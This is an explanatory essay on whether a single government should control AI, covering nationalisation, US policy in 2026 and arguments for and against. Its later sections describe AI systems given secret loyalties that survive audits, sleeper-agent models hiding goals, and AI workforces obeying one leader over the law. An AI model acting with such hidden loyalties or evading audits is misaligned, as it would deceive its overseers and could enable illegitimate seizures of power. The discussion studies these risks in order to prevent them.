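# Should one government be allowed to control a transformative technology? The arguments for and against

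## What it means for one government to control a transformative technology

A transformative technology is one that can change the balance of economic or military power as much as industrialisation or nuclear weapons did. Since 1945 people have argued about whether a single government should control such a technology, at first over atomic energy and more recently over artificial intelligence (AI). The argument arises when the technology is within reach, its benefits look very large, and accepting it means that one state will control it.

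AI is a concrete example. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose he is right, and suppose that finishing such a system takes more computing power, electricity and protection against spies than anyone but a state can provide. The state agrees to help on condition that it directs the work and decides who may use the result. Refusing the offer may mean losing the cures, delaying them, or leaving them to a rival state with worse conditions. Amodei describes a related dilemma in the same essay: not building AI forgoes the benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast is reckless. That dilemma is about who builds AI and how fast, but a country that builds it carefully and ahead of its rivals can still put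 the finished system in the wrong hands.

Many people have a say in the decision. Scientists can join the project or stay away from it. Firms choose whom to sell to and on what terms. Legislators fund the project and decide whether to limit it. Allied governments may own something the project needs, such as uranium ore or chip-making machines, and can ask for a share in return. Voters tend to be the last to get a say, as when the American public first heard of the atomic bomb after it had destroyed Hiroshima.

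People can respond to the prospect of one government controlling a transformative technology in four ways. They can accept it because they think the benefits, or the danger from rivals, justify it. They can insist that the technology have several holders, so that each has to take the others into account. They can seek shared control, in which several states jointly own, run or license the technology. Or they can wait, and go without the benefits until the safeguards are better.

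### Three more terms

Steam power is the clearest example of a transformative technology. It multiplied what a worker could produce, and the same engines drove gunboats up the rivers of China. President Donald Trump has said that many people consider AI "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That is a forecast, but a technology counts as transformative because of what it can do, so the fight over control can start before the effects arrive.

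A sole holder is the only government that can use the technology fully. The United States was the sole holder of the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. A country whose hospitals rent access to a foreign AI model uses AI, but not fully, because the supplier or the government behind it can end that access.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could overcome all opposition. A state that could find and disable every rival's missiles before launch would have one. A government that is alone in controlling a technology may still lack such an advantage if the technology is scarce, slow to use or easy to defend against.

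Lock-in is a political outcome that elections, revolt, outside pressure or the death of a ruler can no longer reverse. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for more than three decades, but Spaniards voted in free elections within two years of his death in 1975. If a dictator's police and soldiers were machines bound to his instructions, his regime might survive his death.

### Three separate dangers

People who object to control by one government often have different fears in mind, and the same reassurance will not meet all of them.

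A government dominates other countries when it uses its technological lead to dictate to them. It need not be a tyranny to do this. Britain had a parliament and a lively press in the 1840s, but the Chinese had no vote in its decision to use steam gunboats to help force open their ports.

Oppression at home means a government using the technology against its own people. East Germany was never a leading power, yet its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and far more informers to watch a population of about 16 million. Surveillance on that scale used to require a great deal of human labour, but AI that can listen, read and sort would remove the need for much of it.

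A few people inside a government could seize the state, even if that government has treated foreigners and citizens decently. Coups have depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament building, but the officers did not attack. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power illegitimately by relying on AI instead of human supporters, so nobody is left whose refusal could stop it. The group might be a president's circle, a few generals, or the handful of engineers and officials with access to the systems.

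The three dangers also need different remedies. A rival power with the same technology offers some protection against domination abroad, but it doesn't help dissidents in either country. Courts and elections protect citizens but give foreigners no say. A court ruling also does little against people who command the machines needed to enforce it. People who argue that a democracy can safely hold a technology have usually answered only the worry about oppression at home.

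### Degrees of control

Governments seldom go from no control to full control in one step. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that nationalisation usually begins with equity stakes, subsidies, procurement and national-security vetoes, and that by this standard the nationalisation of AI has already begun. The term "nationalisation" is more useful in a narrower sense, meaning that a government takes ownership or full command of private firms or projects. Most of the measures Kalash lists give a government influence over a firm but not the use of the firm's technology.

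Government control of a technology can be divided into six degrees, ordered by how far the government can use the technology for its own purposes. A higher degree of control does not necessarily do more harm to a firm. For example, a ban on release could ruin a company that would be barely affected if the government owned a small share of it.

The weakest form of control is the power to block. An official or a judge can stop a company from training or releasing a model, but this power does not give the government a model to use.

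An equity stake makes the government a part-owner, and how much control it gains depends on the votes attached to its shares. A few per cent of non-voting shares bring dividends and perhaps more willingness from the firm to listen, while a controlling share lets the government choose who runs the firm and is effectively full ownership. Washington already holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and India may take a small one in the AI company Sarvam in return for public support. Kalash worries mostly that such stakes will lead to lax regulation, because a state that profits from a company may hesitate to investigate it. He would put the shares in a separate public fund and cap or suspend their votes.

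Under an exclusive contract, the firm stays private and supplies the technology, or the best version of it, to only one government. The firm keeps some leverage because it can let the contract lapse or withdraw service. In June 2026 the Trump administration moved to reduce that leverage in military AI through a memorandum. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the memorandum requires departments to ensure that no entity, commercial or otherwise, can act without prior approval to disable, degrade or modify an AI system on which American forces depend. The rule does not make any supplier exclusive, but it concerns who sets the terms of military use, which was also the issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

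Legal compulsion does not require the firm's consent. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets an American president make a company fill government orders before those of its other customers. A harsher law could force a company to hand over its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A government can also use compulsion to cut off other users. In June 2026, the US administration ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two models. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that the Commerce Department later lifted the order.

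When a government owns a firm outright, it owns the weights and the computers and can appoint the managers. But the firm is still a company, with its own accounts and employees who can quit and talk. A project run directly by the state has less of this independence. In the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the US Army chose the sites, directed the contractors and decided who could know what.

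A government becomes the sole holder of a technology when it can use the technology fully and keep others from doing so. The six degrees of control vary widely in how well they meet these two conditions.

| Degree of control | Can the government use the technology fully? | Can it keep others from using it? |
|---|---|---|
| Power to block | No | Only where its own law applies |
| Equity stake | No, unless the shares carry command of the firm | No, with the same exception |
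| Exclusive contract | Yes, within the contract's terms | Yes, if no other firm can supply an equal |
| Legal compulsion | Yes, as far as the law goes | Yes, at home |
| Outright ownership | Yes | Yes, if it owns every firm that matters |
| State-run project | Yes | Yes, until rivals copy it or catch up |

Even the strongest degrees of control depend on how far behind the next competitor is. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says American AI companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If so, a government that took over one American company would be one of several holders of the technology. If it took over all of them, it might be the only holder for less than a year, or even less if a spy copied the weights.

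A short lead may still be a bigger advantage than it seems. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because AI now helps with the work. If only the leader speeds up this way, a six-month lead becomes a growing gap in capability, but the gap may stay the same if the followers speed up too. We can't tell which is happening from METR's estimate, because it covers only one company.

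### Frontier AI in December 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Private American companies build them, and Chinese firms are behind them. The leading American companies can raise enormous sums without government help. WPXI reported that Anthropic raised $81 billion on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record.

The federal government's main instrument is a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, though researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control in the accord. Companies should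 monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the reported problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed at a meeting on 3 December to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees aim to meet by that same day in January. A company that misses one of these dates will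 have broken its word without breaking any law. The accord therefore gives the government even less control than a power to block would.

The Super Intelligence Force could change that. Trump created this task force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI, and it has 120 days to send him its recommendations, according to MeriTalk (2026). It adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026), so the deadline falls in February 2027 whether the 120 days run from the task force's creation or from its charter. Its head, the director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" and is considering requiring AI developers to report incidents. Such a requirement would give officials information they would need for any stronger form of control, but no authority to direct the developers' work.

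Besides Clayton, the Force includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. It reports to the president and his chief of staff. Kalash had warned in July that a government cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once without firm separation between the roles. The Force puts officials responsible for the last three of those roles in one group.

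The government may also become a shareholder. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving it a 5 per cent stake so that citizens can share in the gains from AI. The talks are a long way from a transfer of shares, and a stake that size would not by itself let officials direct the company's research or use its best models.

Anthropic has asked for stronger measures. In 2025 it backed laws that were mainly about transparency because, as Amodei explained in June 2026, rules written too early would miss the real risks. By 30 November he was outlining binding legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and take in independent evaluators who see nearly as much as employees do. A speed limit would keep AI short of full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems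 improve themselves and build their successors without human involvement. The last principle is what he calls "pacing the frontier of AI". He still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That reason concerns domination from abroad and doesn't address what a democratic government might do with powers over AI at home.

Two of the principles described in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) include a power to block AI models. Under the testing principle, authorities following a clear procedure could halt a model's release, and even its training or use inside the company, if it posed a risk society could not accept. The pacing principle means, in Amodei's words, "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching gains in safety and security. The speed limit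 would also require a wait of roughly 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve its successor, and the responsible agency could extend that wait.

A government has less control over a company if officials must persuade a judge before blocking a model than if their order stands until a judge lifts it. In a letter of 15 October to California's governor, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to ask a court to block a dangerous model. Under the company's draft federal bill, the Commerce Department would likewise go to a federal court with an independent evaluator's assessment, according to an Anthropic official quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. In September, a group of senators had discussed the reverse arrangement, in which the government blocks first and the company goes to court afterwards.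 CNA reported that Congress had not moved forward on that proposal by late October.

A law that lets the government block models too dangerous for the public would also have to specify whether the ban covers the armed forces. If it does, the government can't use a blocked model either. If it doesn't, officials can keep a model off the market and still run it themselves. The power to block looks like the mildest form of control, but in that case it would make them the only people in the country allowed to use the model.

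## The case for accepting control by one government

Some people would accept control by one government, and a few would go much further. They give five reasons: elected officials have more right than companies to control such power, only a state can guard the technology against other states, a single project is freer to slow down, a strong authority can stop dangerous inventions from spreading, and the technology is better held by a democracy than by a dictatorship. A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the others.

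### Force belongs under elected authority

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in March 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. According to Futurism, Altman said it had long seemed that way to him, but added that he didn't know and that such a project did not look very likely on the current course.

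Altman offered little more than a hunch, but the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for outright seizure in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on 30 October 2026. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction held by a few owners whom the public has no reason to trust and no way to inspect. His main evidence is Anthropic's draft federal bill. On his reading, it would let regulators block a model only if the model risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage. A private company was therefore proposing how much harm the public should tolerate. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman called the matter "a sovereignty question" and argued that the government should use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without compensating their owners.

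Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reaches a similar view from a very different political position. He says he would almost never favour heavy government involvement in industry. But in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence will be, at least at first, the most powerful weapon any military has. Democracies decided long ago that elected governments should command the military. He therefore considers it radical to leave such a weapon with chief executives, who might use it to overthrow the government.

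The economists Taimur Baig, of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, argued in May 2026 for nationalising parts of the AI industry. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) summarises their article as arguing that a handful of firms could turn economic power into political power, and that public ownership would make that harder. The public also paid for much of the early research and produced the data the models train on, so it may deserve a dividend.

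All these versions face the problem that a government can own a weapon without its voters, or even its legislature, having any say over it. Neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this in a footnote and suggests that the Senate confirm the leading officials of an AI project. Ackerman's approach has the same problem, because the Defense Production Act gives its powers to the president. Ackerman himself complains that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state.

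Aschenbrenner replies that the alternatives have a worse record. He argues that courts, constitutional limits and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American government for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies failed the first time they were tested. The best-known case is OpenAI, whose board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

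This reply works better for nuclear weapons than for AI. Aschenbrenner warns that a chief executive could seize power without help from employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president whose army no longer needed soldiers could likewise stage an AI-enabled coup.

### Only a state can keep other states out

The security argument is about theft, since a spy who copies a model's weights gets the result of years of work and billions of dollars of spending. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says AI companies need to protect both their model weights and their training methods, which he calls algorithmic secrets. He thinks the secrets need protection years before the weights do. He estimates that the secrets could be worth as much to China as 10 to 100 times more computing power, whereas American export controls on chips raise the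 cost of computing for Chinese companies perhaps threefold.

Stolen weights would matter most once AI can do AI research. A country far behind could copy such a model, have it improve itself and catch up almost at once. Aschenbrenner says this scenario keeps him up at night.

Aschenbrenner's second premise is that private companies can't stop a determined state from stealing their technology. Google DeepMind, which he thinks may have the best security of any lab, rates security on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 should hold off North Korea, and level 4 gives a lab some chance against the most capable intelligence services. In 2024, he says, the company placed itself at level 0. In one theft from Google, an employee pasted AI code into a note-taking app, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to his own account, and Google did not notice at the time. Aschenbrenner also cites an unnamed security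 expert who believed that China could probably steal AGI weights even after a private crash programme, and that only something like a government project could bring the odds of theft below 10 per cent.

Such a project would cut its data centres off from the internet and guard them like military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, and no one could run code without a colleague's approval. A company could pay for some of this, but it can't investigate its employees as a security service does or threaten them with prison for leaking. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further than Aschenbrenner and says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American labs already.

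Critics answer that governments have kept a technological lead without taking over the industries behind it. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* gives the examples of electricity, steel, explosives and computing. Armies depend on all four, but the state is mostly a customer. Private labs may also be able to improve their defences. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a leader of a cross-industry group of about 40 people describes its plan to give American labs the option of level 5 security within three years. Level 5 is the highest level on a scale devised by the research institute RAND.

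Aschenbrenner's favourite historical example also supports the critics' case better than his own. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. German scientists, whose own measurement was faulty, gave up on graphite and pursued an approach that failed. Szilard and Fermi kept their secret a year before the American government began a full-scale bomb programme, and Soviet spies infiltrated that programme.

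The defenders' best reply is that competition discourages each lab from tightening security on its own. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that protection against states would slow research a lot, so a company that adopted it alone would fall behind. Aschenbrenner thinks the country should gladly accept a 10 per cent slowdown to keep its methods from being stolen, even though no single company wants to go first. This is a good reason for the government to impose one security standard on every lab and help them meet it, but a weaker reason for it to own the labs.

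### A single project can afford to slow down

The argument from time rests on the danger of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. Checking for it may take months, and a company that stops to check may lose to one that doesn't. Aschenbrenner expects this pressure to be worst during what he calls the intelligence explosion, when AI takes over AI research and makes a decade's progress in about a year. He imagines officials wondering whether ambiguous test results justify delaying the next training run by three months, just as they learn that China has stolen the current model.

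Aschenbrenner argues that Western labs with a lead of one to two years could spend an extra six months on safety research, while a lead of one to two months would leave them no extra time for it. He wants the labs to merge so that they stop racing one another and can "spend some of our lead" together.

The merger could happen without formal nationalisation. Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government, in which the labs would work with the Pentagon roughly as Boeing does. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how a president might use the Defense Production Act to the same end. The act allows the president to put government orders first and to control the distribution of essential supplies. If a government project took up the necessary computing power, nobody else could train a frontier model, which would be close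 to a ban on private ones.

A merger of American labs would not slow China, however. If Amodei is right that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, the merged project would start with that lead rather than the one to two years in Aschenbrenner's example. A six-month delay for safety would use up at least half of that lead. The merger would help only if better security or tighter chip controls then lengthened the lead.

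A project created to win a race is also unlikely to stop to check its work. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but they kept working after Germany's defeat. *Against Aschenbrenner* adds that treating AI as a contest for national survival helps bring about the race that Aschenbrenner says he is only predicting. Other governments read such essays too, and a crash programme in Washington would give Beijing a strong reason to start its own.

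Aschenbrenner replies that he would offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to use superintelligence against them if they gave up their own projects. He also insists that the government will step in regardless of what anyone thinks, so it is better for it to start early and have a couple of years to prepare. He admits that he isn't confident a government project would be competent.

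The strength of the second reply depends on how accurate his forecasts are. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared them with events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the technology and infrastructure predictions he examined had come true, had some support or were on course. Most of the political ones had not come true. The labs had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions of dollars for AI, the democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition, and export controls had loosened instead of tightening.

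Aschenbrenner gave the project until 2028, so he could still be right. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and the Super Intelligence Force is at least a sign of greater attention. But the companies remain separate. Aschenbrenner also predicted in June 2024 that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That deadline has passed, and outsiders have no good way to know whether the leaks happened.

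Competing companies can slow down a little on their own. In late 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by more than six weeks while it still had competitors. But that is well short of the six months Aschenbrenner has in mind.

### Some inventions may be too dangerous to spread

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do some harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity can't put a ball back once it has drawn it, and Bostrom thinks it has avoided a black ball so far more through luck than care.

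Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In Bostrom's imagined world, governments could not keep the method secret for long, because students would rediscover it, and they could not remove all the glass and metal. He considers it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000 potential attackers, each able to destroy a city.

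The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of world output lasting over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features:

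- States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism exists for making states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom doubts that gentler remedies would be enough. He thinks stopping all technological progress would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He also expects little from making people less violent. He estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows beforehand how many attackers it would take to cause a disaster with a new weapon. The number might be anywhere from one to a million, and he treats each factor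 of ten in such a range as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers covers only about three-tenths of one factor of ten, so it would prevent disaster in about 5 per cent of cases if the range spans six factors of ten, and in about 10 per cent if it spans three.

That leaves much stronger government. If individuals can cause the devastation, every state has to be able to catch them while they prepare. Bostrom describes an extreme system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyzes the recordings, and officers intervene when they see something suspicious. If the danger comes from states, for example because a new weapon greatly favors whoever strikes first, domestic policing can't remove it, so some authority has to be able to restrain the states themselves. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, a single superpower would "theoretically"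 suffice if it were dominant enough to impose a rescue plan on everyone else in an emergency.

He treats the hypothesis as an open question and doesn't say whether stronger government would be worth its dangers. One danger is lock-in, in which a world government controlled by the wrong ideology or interest group might never allow anyone to try an alternative. But he warns against waiting for proof. A surveillance system takes years to build, and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond, so he considers building the system early and keeping most of it switched off.

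Khanna objects to the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, and soldiers can guard it, but AI is code and knowledge that have already spread to thousands of researchers, and free Chinese models are on laptops across the world. Aschenbrenner replies that this is true only of older systems. He expects the best ones to cost hundreds of billions of dollars to train, leaving two or three serious developers, and he expects freely available models to stay a couple of years behind. Khanna accepts that the comparison has some force for the most advanced models.

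A two-year gap delays the spread of a dangerous ability without preventing it. Anyone with enough computing power might be able to do in 2029 what only one government could do in 2027. The government would have to use the interval to build defences, or else stop developers in every other country from releasing their models. Stopping them would require the kind of dominance over other states that Bostrom describes, which is far more than control over its own companies.

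### A democracy as the lesser evil

Amodei makes the best-known version of the last argument. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay, proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear lead in AI by building quickly, securing its supply of chips and keeping chips from adversaries. The coalition would use the lead to become militarily superior, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it, until even its opponents found it better to accept the offer than to compete. A Daily Maverick article (2024) remarked on his wish to make the West "stronger and scarier than its enemies" in an essay mostly about curing disease and ending poverty.

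Supporters argue that AI will decide which countries are powerful, that someone will lead, and that a dictatorship in the lead would be worse than a democracy and harder to remove. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a country with the equivalent of 100 million geniuses in its data centres could assign 10 million each to military strategy, making drones and intelligence work. He suggests that a country three years behind might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

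In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei limits what the democracies may do with this advantage. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* quotes Amodei's rule that democracies should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He names four tools of oppression: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI that gives strategic advice. He rules out using surveillance or propaganda against a democracy's own population. He finds autonomous weapons and strategic AI harder to judge because a democracy may need them against an enemy, but he worries that too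 few people would have their "fingers on the button".

Some critics reject the argument's premise that democracies are good and autocracies are bad. The magazine Current Affairs calls this view of Amodei's "shockingly simplistic" and points out that he is handing AI to the world's most lethal military under a president who has just invaded another country. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the matter. According to The Decoder, his company had a $200 million Pentagon contract when the essay came out.

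Amodei replies that being a democracy isn't enough. Members of his coalition would have to renounce AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for their own citizens, such as a ban on fully autonomous weapons at home. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he also writes that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. These conditions deal mainly with domestic oppression and give people in other countries much less protection. Amodei wants to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which the targeted governments would be unlikely to see as defence.

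In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark thinks the strategy is against American interests whatever one believes about democracy. Comparing who might hold AGI makes sense only if the winner can control it, and he argues that nobody yet knows how. Amodei's answer is the safety tests and speed limits he now wants in law. Those measures make the strategy less reckless, but they also reduce the lead it depends on.

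### How much control each argument supports

| Argument | Least control that would satisfy it | Does it require a sole holder? |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Legal power to overrule the companies on any military use | No |
| Security | One compulsory security standard for all labs, with state help | No, although it aims to keep the technology from foreign states |
| Time | Command of every leading project in the country | Yes, or a group of states with one joint project, for as long as the safety work lasts |
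| Proliferation | Power to stop dangerous uses in every country | Yes, or a global institution with the same power |
| Lesser evil | Control over who may buy chips and the best models | No, several democracies could hold the technology |

The argument from legitimacy does not justify only one government having the technology. Britain and France each have nuclear weapons under elected leaders, and neither leader's authority depends on the other country being unarmed. An American election gives the president a mandate from Americans, but it is not a reason for the Japanese to go without the technology.

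Even Aschenbrenner, whose plan is the most centralised, wants Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO allies to join the United States' superintelligence project, partly because they would act as a check on how the technology is used. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against others without each other's consent.

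The arguments also conflict in practice. Good security limits how many people know what the project is doing, but legitimacy requires that legislators know enough to object. Each month that a democracy uses to make its AI safe also shortens its lead over the dictatorship it fears by a month, so a government that accepted control both to make AI safe and to stay ahead would have to decide how much of the lead to give up.

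## The case for refusing and keeping several holders

Opponents of letting one government control a transformative technology worry about what could stop that government if it turned bad. Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, as Soviet officers did in August 1991, so a ruler has to keep enough of them willing to help.

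Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) that advanced AI could end this dependence, even in an established democracy. They mean AI that can control robots and that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, running a bureaucracy, persuading people and breaking into computers. They estimate that one project in 2030 could run 1 to 10 billion copies of such AI if it used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. The copies would work day and night, about five times as many hours as people do, so they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. At the time, AI was far from able to do these things, but the three researchers noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

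Three developments would make an AI-enabled coup easier for a chief executive, a president or a general: AI workforces loyal to a single leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

### AI workforces loyal to one leader

A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him alone, and he could do it openly. A president who is commander-in-chief has a respectable reason for wanting military robots to follow his orders. If a rival is automating its army, his generals will want to deploy the robots quickly. Forethought gives the example of robots that are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule about which comes first, and that might therefore carry out an illegal order.

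It is hard to write a rule for when an armed robot should refuse orders. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is, and few officers would trust a weapon to decide between them. A robot must be able to refuse orders if it is to prevent a coup, but it could then also refuse in the middle of a battle.

A leader can seize power this way only if AI is good enough to replace people, if the army or the government actually replaces them with it, and if it obeys him over the law. He doesn't need to automate the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters kept the other units from intervening.

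Loyal AI would also change civilian government. Many governments have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff, and a ruler with cheap AI officials could use all of them against his opponents. Strikes would be much less effective if machines did the work. A government that raised most of its money by taxing AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered, a problem some oil-rich countries already have.

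### Secret loyalties

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution while it works for someone else, as a human spy does. Forethought thinks the head of an AI project is the person most likely to create one. He could replace his researchers with AI that obeys him and order it to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next. Years later, an army might test its new robots thoroughly and still miss the loyalty, because the AI that helped design them was already working for him.

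Researchers have built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But in April 2025, the deceptions people could train into models were basic and easy to discover, and the training took a lot of technical work. It would have been very difficult for anyone to put a secret loyalty into a leading model without colleagues noticing.

The plan therefore works only if AI does so much of the research that few people are left to notice, and if the loyalty survives every audit. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that detection methods will improve too, so hiding a loyalty may not become easier than finding one. But they worry that outside auditors will have weaker AI than the project they are checking, or won't have access to its training data.

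### Exclusive access to the strongest capabilities

A small group could also keep the best AI for itself. If its AI were far better at hacking than anyone else's, the group might take over the army's existing robots. It might develop and build weapons without employing anyone who could report it. Or it might use AI for advice on how to win elections, find loopholes in the constitution and remove the checks on its power one at a time. This last method requires no robots, and elected leaders have often weakened their countries' institutions without AI.

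The secret weapons programme is the hardest of these to believe. Forethought expects automated factories to make secrecy much easier, but a factory still needs land, electricity and materials, and others can notice large purchases of them.

Exclusive access requires a long lead over other projects and few people inside the leading project who can use its best models. Forethought expects both conditions to become more likely. Fewer organisations will be able to afford the most advanced training, and the first project to automate AI research may widen its lead. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them. They will probably keep the most dangerous abilities from the public and most employees, but a chief executive or a president can demand an exemption in the name of productivity or national security.

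The three developments strengthen one another. A leader with exclusive access could plant secret loyalties that nobody else had the skill to find, and could ask his AI advisers how to persuade the army to buy robots that obey him.

A single national project would make this easier. No outsider would understand its systems well enough to audit them, and if the project audited them with its own AI, that AI might share their secret loyalty. The army would depend on one supplier, so a single flaw could compromise every AI system the army used. If several projects were about equally capable, the army could use AI from one to monitor the AI from another.

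Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar rely mostly on reasoning and hypothetical scenarios, because nobody has yet staged an AI-enabled coup. Their historical argument is stronger. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely faced even an attempt, because their soldiers were loyal to democratic institutions and expected other soldiers to be loyal too. Replacing those soldiers with machines would remove that protection. A democracy's risk of a coup therefore depends largely on how far it automates its army, which a government can decide separately from who builds the AI.

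### Why the result might be permanent

Most dictatorships end, and their weak points are known. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked whether a totalitarian regime, which tries to control every part of life, could last indefinitely. He thought succession was the main problem for such regimes. Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin within three years of Stalin's death, and Deng Xiaoping began to open China's economy little more than two years after Mao's.

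A regime could try to prevent this by keeping its future leaders away from foreign ideas. But as long as freer countries exist, leaders who know nothing about them will fall behind. In a draft of the chapter quoted by Econlib (2005), Caplan concludes that the most dangerous technology is whatever helps solve the problem of succession, and that the most dangerous political change is movement towards world government, which would remove the outside competition.

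Advanced AI might solve the problem of succession, because a ruler would no longer need an heir who shares his beliefs. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a set of goals exactly and to run institutions that pursue them for millions of years or longer. Digital systems don't grow old, and their owner can store many copies of the same instructions, compare them and repair any that have changed. An AI with detailed knowledge of the ruler's goals can also work out what he would have wanted in situations he never foresaw.

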